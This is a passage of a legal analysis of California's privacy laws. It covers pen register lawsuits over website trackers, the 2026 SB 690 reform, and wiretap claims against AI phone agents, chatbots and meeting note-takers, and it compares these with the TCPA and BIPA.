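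Rijo notes that one law firm alone had filed more than 120 suits by March 2024. Most of the defendants' practices were far more common than Kochava's. In *Shah v. Fandom* (2024), visitors to GameSpot, a video game site run by Fandom, complained about three trackers that sent their IP addresses to outside companies each time they came back. (The lead plaintiff, Vishal Shah, is not the Vivek Shah whose filings a judge later restricted.) Fandom replied that people necessarily reveal their IP addresses when they visit any website. The federal judge answered that agreeing to give Fandom your address is different from agreeing to give it to companies you've never heard of. Fandom also warned that the lawsuit could "unsettle the basic operating rules of the Internet". The judge conceded that this might be so, but thought only the Legislature could narrow a statute written so broadly.

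Most federal trial judges in California have followed these two rulings. Both were decided on motions to dismiss, so neither court found that anyone had broken the law. In January 2026 a federal judge set one limit, holding that the software inside Apple's own apps was not a pen register because it was part of the source of a communication, not a separate process recording it. That distinction is sensible, but it favors companies large enough to write their own analytics over small businesses, such as plumbers, that use Google's and remain exposed to lawsuits.

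State trial judges mostly rejected the same argument, for different reasons. In *Licea v. Hickory Farms* (2024), a Los Angeles judge distinguished *Greenley* because the complaint mentioned only an IP address, not anything like a unique fingerprint. He added that under the plaintiff's reading, every site a person chose to visit would violate the statute. Later that year, another judge wrote in *Casillas v. Transitions Optical* that the statute "did not, and does not, criminalize the process by which all websites communicate", as quoted in Inside Class Actions' *Court Holds CIPA's Pen Register Provision Does Not Impose Liability* (2024).

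In *Sanchez v. Cars.com* (2025), which went furthest, the court decided that the section reached only technology for tracing telephone numbers, according to Inside Class Actions' *Courts Hold CIPA's Pen Register Provision Does Not Apply to Internet Communications* (2025). The judge relied on the history of AB 929, which legislators had presented purely as a law enforcement measure. Another Los Angeles judge took the same view of the section in May 2026 and permanently dismissed claims against the software company NetScout, according to Mintz (2026), the law firm that won the case.

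The weakness of the telephone reading is that California copied a federal definition that already covered the internet. A federal court in Washington had applied that definition to email in 2006. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called both readings reasonable but preferred the online one for this reason. The telephone reading would also have excused Kochava. *Licea* draws a better line, between an address that any website must receive and a profile that someone has built, although the word "addressing" hardly suggests it.

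None of these trial rulings binds another judge. Three weeks after *Licea*, a different Los Angeles judge let a claim against Choice Hotels go ahead, and Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Court Refuses to Dismiss Pen Register Claim* (2024) describes the two complaints as nearly identical. The Los Angeles Times, whose site used the same three companies' trackers as GameSpot, failed to get its case dismissed in federal court, where it faced billions in potential damages. Spencer Fane's *CIPA Website Tracking Lawsuits* (2026) reports that a judge approved the newspaper's $3.85 million settlement in June 2026, three weeks after a state court dismissed a near-identical claim with prejudice, which barred the plaintiff from filing it again.

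### Does sharing an IP address hurt anyone?

Federal courts can hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury, even when a statute awards money without one. In *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025), Ashley Popa sued under Pennsylvania's wiretap law after browsing a pet supply store's website that used Microsoft software to record visitors' clicks and mouse movements. The Ninth Circuit held that she had no concrete injury because she had not pointed to anything embarrassing or otherwise private that the software had collected. The judges compared the recording to a store clerk watching shoppers to learn which aisles are popular.

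Defendants in pen register cases now rely on *Popa*, which helps them because an IP address reveals less about a person than a recording of everything they did on a page. Plaintiffs can reply that the *Fandom* judge found the injury in companies tracking people across repeated visits for advertising, which is more than a clerk does. *Uncertainty Continues in California on CIPA Section 638.51 Claims* (Durham, 2026) treats *Popa* as reaffirming what plaintiffs must show, but *Popa* did not decide whether collecting IP addresses meets that requirement. In February 2026 the trial judge in *Drummer v. CoStar* certified that question for appeal, as Mondaq's *Appeals Court Cases May Finally Provide CIPA Section 638.51 Guidance* (2026) reports.

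A company that wins under *Popa* can still be sued in state court, because the ruling concerns the power of federal courts. If the company had moved the case out of state court, the federal judge sends it back. CIPA explicitly says that a plaintiff need not have suffered actual damages, but a defendant in a pen register case might still prefer state court, because state judges are more likely to reject the claim. The news agency Reuters has also tried to make the injury argument in state court. CIPA lets only a person "injured by a violation" sue, and Reuters argues that nobody has a privacy interest in an IP address and basic facts about a device.

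### A telephone answer to an internet question

Appellate judges in California did not consider the definition until 2026. Sean Rose had sued Variety, the entertainment magazine, over trackers that allegedly sent visitors' IP addresses to data brokers, who used them to build profiles for sale to advertisers. The trial judge found the federal decisions persuasive and let the case proceed, and Variety asked the Court of Appeal to intervene. In August the court released a tentative ruling, a draft that judges share with the parties before oral argument and can still change.

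In *Variety Media, LLC v. Superior Court*, the California Court of Appeal tentatively rejected Variety's main argument, that the statute covers only telephone surveillance. The court drew on the same history as the *Sanchez* judge but reached the opposite conclusion. It reasoned that the 2015 Legislature wanted police to be able to comply with federal law, which already covered internet communications. A telephone-only definition would have left officers open to federal liability for the monitoring that the Legislature meant to authorize. The court also declined to apply the rule of lenity, because decades of federal decisions had given fair notice of what the words meant.

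Variety won anyway, on an argument that it had first made in its reply brief. A pen register on your telephone line records the numbers you call. It has no reason to record your own number, which the police already know. A visitor's IP address is like the visitor's own number, because it identifies where the request came from. So the judges tentatively limited "pen register" to tools that record where an outgoing message is going. Set beside the definition of a trap and trace device, this reading leaves a gap:

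| | Shows where the message is going | Shows where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing message | Pen register | Neither device (the visitor's IP address) |
| Incoming message | Neither device | Trap and trace device |

A plaintiff would have a hard time getting around the gap by calling the tracker a trap and trace device. In *Aviles v. LiveRamp* (2025), a state judge had already faulted a complaint for not alleging any software that collected incoming contact information on the plaintiff's device.

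An easier way around this is to base the claim on the address of the page being visited, which is a destination and which trackers commonly report, instead of on the IP address. Rose had screenshots showing that Variety's trackers recorded fields naming variety.com. The judges could not tell whether the trackers had captured this as the request went out or had sent a separate message about it afterwards, so they would have let Rose amend his complaint. *Doe* raised a similar question about timing. The draft would probably end the simplest suits, and it would push the others into expensive arguments over the order in which a browser sends its messages.

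### Forty plumbers and a food bank

The best-known figures on the scale of this litigation come from the Alliance for Legal Fairness, the business-backed sponsor of the bill that eventually ended most of these suits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the alliance as counting about 600 lawsuits against California businesses when its effort began in early 2025, and 4,000 eighteen months later. If that is right, plaintiffs were filing nearly 200 a month. The alliance also said that tens of thousands more businesses had received demand letters, and that settlement demands started at $20,000.

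It named a plumbing company, a bakery and the Sacramento Food Bank among the targets. It also described a Los Angeles lawyer with a solo practice who went after about 40 plumbing and heating companies around Sacramento. The plaintiff in every case was another lawyer, and neither had been a customer of any of the companies. At $5,000 per visit, a single visit to each site would support about $200,000 in claims.

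These numbers come from a lobbying group and appear to include suits under other parts of CIPA, since the alliance complained that many plaintiffs were also using sections 631 and 632. We also can't tell from a count of lawsuits how many involved a company like Kochava. But the committee, which rejected the alliance's preferred bill, agreed that pen register claims made up most of the surge. It thought the claims generally targeted harmless operations, and that companies settled quickly because the potential liability was so large.

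Large companies have more reason to fight. Kiefer, Landis and Thomassen (2026) point out in *CIPA Tracking Cases Hit Class Certification* that plaintiffs who survive a motion to dismiss still face substantial obstacles to certifying a class, which helps a newspaper with millions of readers. A plumber facing one claimant never reaches that stage and will usually settle early, because settling costs less than fighting the claim.

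### The exemption that went too far

The obvious fix was to change the definition, and the first version of Senator Anna Caballero's bill, SB 690, tried to do that. The bill passed the Senate 35 to 0 in 2025. That version would have excluded anything done for a "commercial business purpose" from the definition of a pen register and from CIPA's rules on wiretapping and recording. The new term covered any use of personal information that consumers can opt out of under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), the state's general privacy law, and any use that furthers a "business purpose" as the CCPA defines it.

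The bill stalled that year after labor leaders and advocates for victims of domestic violence objected. When it came back in 2026, the Assembly committee concluded that the exemption went further than even its supporters seemed to intend. It covered criminal as well as civil liability, and it was not limited to websites. A company that secretly recorded private conversations could have claimed the exemption if the recording served a commercial purpose. The committee also doubted that consumers could opt out of surveillance that nobody had clearly disclosed to them.

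Another problem with the CCPA definition was that defendants could have stretched it, as plaintiffs could stretch the existing term. It defines a "business purpose" to include a company's operational purposes "or other notified purposes", as long as the use is reasonably necessary and proportionate. A company could therefore have tried to enlarge its own exemption by adding a line to its privacy notice, and a court would have had to decide whether the use was "proportionate".

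Supporters argued that the CCPA, rather than a wiretap law, should govern online business. That argument fits large companies better than it fits the plumbers. The CCPA applies only to businesses that have more than $25 million in revenue, that buy, sell or share the data of at least 100,000 consumers, households or devices a year, or that earn half their revenue from selling data. Few plumbers meet any of these tests, so for them the first version would have removed one privacy law without replacing it. That may well be the right result for a plumber, but the alliance did not argue for it.

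### Same definition, fewer plaintiffs

The committee left the definition alone and instead changed who could sue. Legislators passed the new version unanimously on August 28, 2026, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30. Only the Attorney General may now bring a pen register claim against a private party if the claim arises from "conduct occurring on an internet website, online application, or mobile application". The change also applies to pending claims in suits filed on or after January 1, 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Curbs CIPA "Pen Register" Suits* (2026). The committee expected constitutional challenges to this retroactive provision, so it added a clause that preserves the rest of the law if a court strikes the provision down.

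This text is much harder to stretch than the first version, because a judge can usually tell from the complaint whether a website or an app was involved. It is less clear how the text applies to marketing emails, where advertisers also put tracking pixels, which are tiny invisible images. If a store learns your IP address when you open its newsletter, it would say this happened "on" a website because the image loaded from a web server, and the plaintiff would say that you never visited a site. The limit also protects only private parties, so it does nothing for Los Angeles's transit authority, which the alliance had listed among the targets of these lawsuits. A plaintiff suing a public agency may face other obstacles, though.

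The reform did not make using trackers legal either. WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026) warns that a future Attorney General could enforce section 638.51 against websites, and the section carries criminal penalties of up to a year in county jail. Fenwick's *California Legislature Passes SB 690* observes that the office has had this power for over a decade and has never used it against tracking technology. The meaning of "pen register" therefore remains unsettled, and a single public official decides when to test it. That official has no financial reason to send demand letters to dozens of small businesses, but if the office continues not to use the law, nobody will enforce it against data brokers.

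Opponents thought the bill would mainly benefit large technology companies. A coalition of privacy and civil rights groups called the first version a "massive carve out that opens the door for Big Tech". The final text is far narrower, but although the sponsors used bakeries as examples, its bar on private suits still protects every private company, however large. Federal judges had let pen register claims go forward against LiveRamp, a data broker, and InMobi, an advertising technology company. If another company secretly collects people's locations through their apps, as Kochava was accused of doing, those people can no longer sue it under section 638.51.

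Legislators could have taken a middle course, protecting the sites that install trackers but keeping private suits against the companies that receive the data and build profiles from it. The alliance argued against this in advance, saying that suits against service providers would raise costs for the small businesses that depend on them. That is a real drawback, but it is also how a privacy law would normally discourage the sale of people's browsing histories. The committee answered that victims of serious surveillance can still sue under other laws. That is mostly true for someone whose medical searches went to an advertiser, but less true for people whose IP address and device details let companies follow them from site to site, since those details are usually not the "contents" of a communication.

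### What plaintiffs file now

*Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories* (Pan, Kiefer and Landis, 2026), published within a day of the signing, describes plaintiffs' firms moving to other claims. Some now use CIPA's wiretap section or the federal Wiretap Act, and others use California's computer-access law, which Amazon invoked against Perplexity. Newsom had anticipated some of this, writing in his signing message that other old parts of CIPA were also "susceptible to abuse by overly aggressive litigants".

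The wiretap claims are harder to bring, because a plaintiff again has to allege that someone intercepted the contents of a message in transit. This requirement should block many complaints about bare IP addresses and let through more cases like the one in Law360's *Laser Hair Removal Co. Can't Shave Google Tracking Suit*, in which a federal judge in California declined to dismiss a wiretap claim against a chain that allegedly shared customers' health information with Google. The requirement is less effective in private arbitration, where, as Pan and colleagues point out, defendants have fewer ways to get a baseless claim punished.

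The newest theory concerns the cookie banners that many sites added in response to CIPA claims. These banners ask visitors to accept or reject tracking, but some malfunction, and the site sets its cookies before the visitor has chosen or after the visitor has said no. Plaintiffs now sue for fraud, because the site promised a choice and did not honor it. Most of these claims have survived motions to dismiss, and a plaintiff can bring one without mentioning a pen register.

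## "Party" or eavesdropper: wiretap claims against AI chat, voice and meeting tools

The 2026 reform that ended most private pen register suits left CIPA's two original eavesdropping provisions, sections 631 and 632, unchanged. Plaintiffs now use them against companies that sell AI phone agents, chat tools and meeting note-takers. The clinic in *Doe* won because Meta had not read anything "in transit", but that defense rarely suits an AI phone agent, which has to work out what callers are saying during the call. Lawyers in these cases argue mostly about whether the AI company is a party to the conversation or an eavesdropper.

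### What the two sections forbid

Judge Susan Illston set out the text of section 631 in the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), a ruling on an AI system that takes pizza orders. The section's four clauses make it a crime to tap a telephone or telegraph line, to read a message in transit without permission, to use information obtained in either way, or to help or hire someone to do any of these things.

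Most AI claims rest on the clause about reading messages. The plaintiff must show that the defendant willfully read, or tried to learn, "the contents or meaning" of a communication while it was in transit, without the consent of every participant. "Contents" means the message a person intended to convey, as opposed to data that the network generates in delivering it. In a phone call to a nurse, the contents are what you say, not the number you dialed. A web address can fall into either category. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a ruling on hospital websites in which a federal judge counted addresses containing words such as "colitis" as contents because they revealed what the patient was reading about.

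Section 632 forbids using an electronic device to record or eavesdrop on a "confidential communication" without everyone's consent. It has no "in transit" requirement, so a secret recording counts even if nobody plays it until later. The plaintiff must show that the conversation was confidential, which the California Supreme Court takes to mean a reasonable expectation that nobody was overhearing or recording it. Plaintiffs can often show this for phone calls, but it is harder for emails and chat messages because judges generally presume that the sender knows they leave a record. A company's own promises can overcome that presumption. One judge declined to apply it to Google's "incognito" browsing mode because Google had told users that the mode would protect their searches.

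### A tape recorder or a friend on the line

Judges created the rule that a party cannot eavesdrop on its own conversation. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man taped his own phone call and later played the tape to other people. The California Court of Appeal rejected the wiretap claim against him, reasoning that each party to a call always knows the other is listening. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman asked a friend to listen in secretly while she talked to her ex-husband, and the California Supreme Court let the ex-husband sue the friend. The court distinguished repeating a conversation afterwards from letting an "unannounced second auditor" hear it live, and added that the auditor could be "a person or mechanical device".

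The Ninth Circuit still follows *Rogers* and relied on it in 2025 to rule for the pizza chain Papa John's, as Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Affirms That CIPA Only Applies to Third Party Eavesdropping* recounts. Plaintiffs also have to plead that the defendant was an outsider to the communication. Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Wiretap Claims Based on Party Exception* (2025) describes a suit against the owner of a browser security add-on, which failed because the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged that the company was an outsider to their searches. The party exception helps defendants much less under section 632, which forbids recording without the consent of "all parties", so a participant who secretly tapes a confidential call can violate it.

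Suppose a restaurant hires an AI company to answer its phone. If the company is like the tape recorder in *Rogers*, the restaurant is just handling its own calls with new equipment. If the company is like the friend in *Ribas*, it may be committing a crime on every call, and the restaurant may be too, because section 631 also punishes anyone who "employs" an eavesdropper.

### Does the vendor use the calls, or could it?

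Federal trial judges have split between two tests for deciding whether a vendor is a tool or a listener. Under the actual-use test, which courts usually call the "extension" approach, the vendor is an extension of its client unless it uses the conversations for its own purposes. The standard example is *Graham v. Noom* (2021), in which FullStory supplied Noom with software that replayed visitors' clicks and keystrokes on Noom's website. The judge compared the software to the tape recorder in *Rogers* because the plaintiffs had not alleged that FullStory used the data itself.

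Under the capability test, a vendor is a third party if it can use the conversations for its own purposes, even if it never does. The leading case is *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), which concerned similar replay software. The judge reasoned that Section 631 already has a separate clause that punishes using what an eavesdropper learned, and that this clause would be redundant if a vendor had to use the information before it counted as an eavesdropper. The judge also pointed out that the court in the earlier *Ribas* case never asked what the friend meant to do with what she heard.

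The textual reason is weaker than it looks. A stranger who taps a phone line is a third party under either test, even if he does nothing with what he hears, so the clauses on reading and on using would still cover different people and would overlap only for vendors. The point about *Ribas* is better. That court was troubled that one party did not know someone else was listening, and a person who calls a business with an AI vendor on the line is in much the same position. But the friend who listened in *Ribas* was clearly not telephone equipment, so the case doesn't settle when software stops being equipment.

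The choice of test mattered in *Ambriz v. Google*. Misael Ambriz had called Verizon's customer service line, which used a Google product for call centers. According to National Law Review's *Extension Vs. Capability* (2025), the product's virtual agent talks to callers and can hand a transcript to a human employee. The Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* dismissed Ambriz's first complaint but let him amend it. The revised complaint survived a motion to dismiss in February 2025. Google had argued that it merely supplied a tool and did not train its AI on the calls, but Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) reports that the court rejected both arguments. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) concludes that "mere capability" may be enough for a claim against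 a vendor to survive a motion to dismiss.

*Taylor v. ConverseNow* came six months later. ConverseNow's AI answers phones at more than a thousand restaurant locations in 43 states. Eliza Taylor called a Domino's in Delano, California, heard "Thank you for calling Domino's", and gave her name, address and credit card number to what she believed was Domino's. Illston adopted the capability test and let the case proceed. Taylor also alleged actual use, quoting ConverseNow's website, which credited "millions of live conversations each month" with improving its "self-learning system". Her claim would probably have survived under either test, as would the claim in *Valencia v. Invoca*, a November 2025 ruling on call-analysis software. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) lists *Valencia* among the decisions adopting the capability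 test.

ConverseNow's second argument, that it was a party because it answered the phone, deserved more attention than it got. An AI agent that asks for your order is not hiding from you, and if Domino's had hired an outside call center, most people would think of the person who answered as someone they had talked to, not as a spy. Illston answered that Taylor had dialed Domino's and thought she was talking to Domino's. But people who reach an outside call center are misled in the same way, and a call center can also use what it hears.

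On section 632, ConverseNow argued that "there is no privacy or confidentiality interest in pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms". Taylor replied that she was suing over her card number. Illston agreed with Taylor, at least at the motion-to-dismiss stage, and distinguished a case in which a customer had only chatted online with Home Depot about orders and exchanges.

### A contract that permits training

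Suppose a veterinary clinic hires an AI company to answer its phone. The contract lets the company train its models on the recordings, but so far it hasn't. A client calls for an appointment and gives her name and card number. Nobody tells her that another company is handling the call.

Under the actual-use test, the AI company is an extension of the clinic, and her section 631 claim should fail. The claim may still survive a motion to dismiss, because she can point to the training clause and allege that the company uses it. Under the capability test, she can show that the company is a third party just by producing the contract.

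If the contract forbids training, the result under the actual-use test is the same as before, but the result under the capability test is no longer clear, because the recordings are still on the AI company's servers and its engineers could train on them. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* describes some courts as treating vendors that keep "rights or abilities" to use the data as eavesdroppers, and in this example the company has the ability but not the right. In *Gladstone v. Amazon Web Services* (2024), a suit over calls to the bank Capital One, the judge noted that there was "no evidence" that Amazon's call software was incapable of using the data for other purposes, something few cloud services could prove about themselves.

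| The AI company's position | Actual-use test | Capability test |
|---|---|---|
| It trains on the clinic's calls | Third party | Third party |
| The contract permits training, but it has never trained | Extension of the clinic | Third party |
| The contract forbids training, but it stores the recordings | Extension of the clinic | Unclear: technically able, legally not |
| The software runs on the clinic's own computers and sends nothing out | Extension of the clinic | Extension of the clinic |

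The capability test would probably work best if courts judged what a vendor is able to do by what its contract permits. If "able" means technically able, almost every company that processes calls on its own servers is an eavesdropper, whatever it promises its clients. The contract is also short, and a judge can read it early in the case, whereas only the vendor knows what it has done with the recordings. A vendor that broke its promise and trained on the recordings anyway would be a third party under either test once the facts came out.

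### "Could" is not always enough

A plaintiff who has shown that the vendor is a third party must still prove that the vendor read something. In *Gutierrez v. Converse*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in July 2025, a shopper who had used the chat feature on Converse's website, which Salesforce helped to run, sued Converse for helping Salesforce to eavesdrop. According to Fisher Phillips' *Federal Appeals Court Hands Out Win in Website Chat Wiretap Case*, the judges found no proof that Salesforce had read her messages or tried to, and its ability to access them was not enough. Mayer Brown (2025) likewise says her evidence showed at most that Salesforce could have read them.

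*Gutierrez* is consistent with *Javier*, because the capability test only decides who counts as an outsider. *Gutierrez* helps a company that stores typed chats much more than one whose AI answers the phone, because the AI can't reply to a caller without processing what the caller said. In *Ambriz*, the allegation that Google learned the contents of the calls no later than Verizon did was enough to survive a motion to dismiss.

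Plaintiffs in federal court also have to show an injury, and here too some judges ask what the software did. In *Thele v. Google*, users complained that Google had turned on its Gemini AI by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet. The litigator Vivian Wen describes the July 2026 ruling against them. They had listed financial, medical and employment information that Gemini "could have" found in their messages, but did not identify anything it had accessed. The judge also noted that they could switch the feature off. JD Supra's *Wiretapping Litigation Shows No Signs Of Slowing In California And Florida* reports a similar result in Los Angeles in December 2025, in a case where a self-described privacy "tester" alleged only what a website's tracker was "capable of collecting". The callers in *Ambriz* and *Taylor* don't have this problem, because nobody disputes that the AI handled their calls.

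### Note-takers

Otter.ai sells an assistant that joins Zoom, Microsoft Teams and Google Meet calls and writes up what people say. The account holder sets it up, and it records everyone in the meeting. In August 2025, in *Brewer v. Otter.ai*, a plaintiff alleged that the company trained its speech recognition on the speech of people who had no account and didn't know about the training. Others joined him, and according to ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026), the plaintiffs in the combined case say the assistant also takes screenshots and creates voiceprints that identify speakers across meetings. Otter's privacy policy leaves it to customers to get consent from "co-workers, friends or other third parties", few of whom see the policy.

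Otter argued that the party rule protects it because it works at the direction of the meeting's host and so isn't a third party. In August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee let the main claims go ahead. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that she relied on allegations that Otter kept the conversations and used them for its own commercial purposes, including developing its AI. Because the plaintiffs alleged actual use, the ruling leaves open whether a note-taking company that never trains on meetings is safe from such claims.

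Lee dismissed the plaintiffs' attempt to recast the recordings as computer hacking, though MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) notes that they may amend. She also found that several plaintiffs had not shown a reasonable expectation of privacy, according to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026).

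Granola, which plaintiffs sued in July 2026, is harder to notice than some other tools because it captures sound directly from its user's computer, so no extra participant appears in the meeting. Federal law may not help those plaintiffs much, since it allows recording if one party to the conversation consents, and the Granola user consents by switching it on. Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies* adds that the named plaintiff lives in Florida, which would make a nationwide class harder to certify if only the California claims survive.

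The federal Wiretap Act also has an exception for communications providers acting in the "ordinary course" of their business. In January 2026 a federal judge in Illinois relied on it to dismiss a suit over the phone company RingCentral's use of AI to transcribe and analyze calls to dental offices. Farley and Saladrigas explain that the judge saw the analysis as essential to RingCentral's core service, an "AI-powered business communications platform". On that reasoning, a phone company can bring AI analysis under the exception by making it part of the service it sells. The exception has a limit, though, as the judge distinguished cases where a company had used the communications for targeted advertising. Farley and Saladrigas expect plaintiffs to favor states with laws like CIPA.

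The harm is clearest in medical offices. In two California suits, patients allege that doctors used AI scribes to record their appointments without asking, and that the software's notes falsely stated that the patients had been informed and had consented. A patient in an examination room plainly expects privacy, so section 632 fits these facts well, whichever test a court applies to the vendor.

Chatbots are the newest targets. *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law* (Dinzeo, 2026) looks at what the Otter ruling might mean for claims over ChatGPT and Grok. A person who types a question into ChatGPT on OpenAI's own site is writing to OpenAI, so the party rule ought to protect the company unless it passes the text to someone else. ConverseNow is in a much weaker position because its callers thought they were talking to a pizza shop. Plaintiffs are still filing claims.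 *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, October 2026) discusses three more cases, including one against the voice AI company SoundHound.

### "A total mess", and what it still catches

Some judges think courts should not have to resolve these questions under CIPA. In *Doe*, Judge Chhabria called the statute's language "a total mess" and wrote that it is often "borderline impossible" to tell whether online conduct falls within it. He urged California's legislators to "erase the board entirely" and write something new.

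Judge Jay Bybee of the Ninth Circuit, concurring in *Gutierrez*, noted that legislators updated CIPA for cellular and cordless phones in 1985, 1990 and 1992, and added a provision that mentions websites and social media in 2017, but never updated section 631 in the same way. "It is not our job to do it for them," he wrote. His opinion concerned the clause on tapping telephone lines, however, and most courts do apply a separate clause, on reading messages, to the internet.

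Neither complaint is strong against the phone cases. Taylor used a telephone, and CIPA's drafters had secret listening on telephone calls in mind in 1967. The unclear word in her case is "party", which would be just as unclear in a statute written last year.

The old wording has also reached online conduct that few people would defend. Flo, a period-tracking app, had promised its users that it would not disclose their health information, but it passed what they entered to Meta through Meta's software. A federal jury found Meta liable under section 632, after concluding that it had intentionally eavesdropped on or recorded confidential communications without consent. In the litigation over hospital websites, plaintiffs allege that Meta's tracking code reported when patients logged in to their accounts and which doctors and conditions they looked up. Their expert visited five hospital sites,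 searched one of them for information on ulcerative colitis, and saw an advertisement about it in his Facebook feed within two hours.

In May 2026 a judge allowed a section 631 claim over another Meta technique to proceed. The plaintiffs say Meta's Android apps listened on internal channels in the phone for an identifier sent by the web browser, which let Meta match people's browsing to their accounts. They also say Meta kept changing the method to avoid detection. Lawmakers writing a list of forbidden tracking tools would find it hard to anticipate this method.

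Some of these cases support the old wording better than others. Flo is the only one in which a jury weighed evidence, and its verdict came under section 632, which does not require proof that Meta read a message in transit. The hospital and Android claims rest so far on allegations, and the hospital plaintiffs could still lose on "in transit", as Doe did. The best argument for keeping section 631 is therefore that its purpose fits these facts, even if its wording may not. The Assembly committee took roughly that view in 2026, when it called section 631 a "key protection" but accepted that it needs reform.

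### What vendors change

Plaintiffs' lawyers find many of their targets by reading vendors' websites. Farley and Saladrigas report that these lawyers look for statements about model training and use published customer lists to find future defendants. The easiest response is to delete claims about learning from millions of calls, which makes a company harder to sue but does nothing to protect callers.

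Under the capability test, a right to train on recordings creates liability even if the vendor never uses it, so vendors have reason to change more than their marketing. The AI company in the veterinary example should give up the training clause, and the clinic should insist on this because it is exposed too. If courts look to technical ability, the company would also have to keep the recordings out of its own reach, for instance by running the software on the clinic's computers. That is expensive for a small vendor. It is also worse for callers, because a phone agent that keeps mishearing a regional accent improves mainly by learning from people who have one.

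The actual-use test creates weaker incentives because a vendor can keep the clause, hold off on training for now, and start when its lawyers think the risk has fallen, and callers would have no way to find out.

Telling callers works under both tests, because liability under each section depends on consent. Farley and Saladrigas doubt that "this call may be recorded" is enough if another company is analyzing the call live. A better notice would name the vendor and mention training. ZwillGen recommends that a vendor get consent itself or build the product so that nobody can use it without consent. A note-taker could, for example, stay off until everyone has clicked "agree". For a pizza order, the notice takes a few seconds, but it would undermine one feature that Taylor complained of, a virtual assistant that gives its "name" and introduces itself as a store employee.

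New wording protects a vendor only for calls made after it takes effect. As Barnes & Thornburg points out, Granola acknowledges in its privacy policy that it cannot extract data from a model once training is complete.

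## Damages per violation: why some unclear terms draw thousands of suits

Plaintiffs filed thousands of suits against websites under California's "pen register" definition and practically none under the nearly identical federal one. The main difference is that Congress left enforcement of the federal law to prosecutors, while California let anyone injured sue for $5,000. The prospect of damages probably explains the gap, since the wording hardly differs.

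In two other laws, either the definition or the damages changed, but not both. The Supreme Court narrowed the definition in a law on automatic phone dialing, and legislators cut the damages in a law on fingerprints and face scans.

### An autodialer in every pocket

Congress passed the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) in 1991, when telemarketers used machines that dialed numbers at random or in sequence, ringing hospital emergency lines and every phone in an office. The act forbids most calls to cell phones from an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialer, without the recipient's consent. Recipients can sue for $500 for each call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. Courts have generally counted a text message as a call.

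An autodialer is equipment that can "store or produce telephone numbers to be called", using a generator of random or sequential numbers. It must also be able to dial those numbers. The definition doesn't make clear which verbs the phrase after the comma modifies. If it modifies both "store" and "produce", a device has to use a number generator to qualify. If it modifies only "produce", any device that stores numbers and dials them is an autodialer, which would include your phone because it can dial from its contact list.

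If a gym texts an offer to 2,000 former members from a list on its computer, without the consent the act requires, it owes at least $1 million under the second reading. Under the first, it owes nothing for using an autodialer, because it typed in the numbers rather than generating them. The federal appeals courts had split on the question, so liability depended on where a company was sued. A note on JD Supra, a site for law firms' articles, described "a mountain of class actions" over two decades, seeking billions of dollars in total.

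The Supreme Court settled the question in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021). As Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Declines To Extend Telephone Consumer Protection Act's Coverage* (2021) recounts, Noah Duguid kept getting texts warning him that someone was trying to log in to an account, though he said he had never used Facebook. He filed a proposed class action, and all nine justices sided with Facebook. Justice Sonia Sotomayor read the phrase about number generators as applying to both verbs. That reading excluded Facebook's system, which texted specific numbers it already had. She added that Duguid's reading "would capture virtually all modern cell phones".

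Duguid had a real grievance, though, and the narrow reading left him with no remedy. It also limited a definition that might have covered every phone in the country to machines that few businesses still use. Shanor, in *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban*, calls the number generator obsolescent, and most marketers now work from lists of customers.

*Supreme Court Sides With Facebook and Limits Federal Robocall Ban* (Levenson, 2021) said the ruling should "significantly reduce" TCPA class actions. That was right about autodialer claims, but other parts of the act carry the same $500 in damages per violation. One covers calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and another lets people on the national Do Not Call list sue a company that solicits them more than once in a year. Plaintiffs moved to these provisions, and by 2024 class actions under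 the act were rising again.

Narrowing one definition in the Telephone Consumer Protection Act mostly changed which definition lawyers argued about. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial", which exposes companies to suits over calls made by AI agents. In 2025 trial judges began to disagree about whether a text is a "telephone call" under the act's Do Not Call provision. Do Not Call claims fit the act's purpose better than the earlier claims did, since people on the list have at least asked to be left alone.

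Months after *Duguid*, Florida passed a telemarketing law with a wider definition, which covered automated systems for the "selection or dialing" of numbers. This law, too, let people sue for $500 per violation. So many suits followed that in 2023 legislators changed "or" to "and". They also required people who get unwanted texts to reply "STOP" and wait 15 days before suing over them.

### One fingerprint, 1,500 violations

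Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) in 2008, after a company that ran fingerprint payments in stores went bankrupt, raising the question of who would get the fingerprints. Before a business collects a biometric identifier, it must tell the person in writing why it is collecting it and for how long, and get a signed release. The term covers fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans and a "scan of hand or face geometry", but not photographs.

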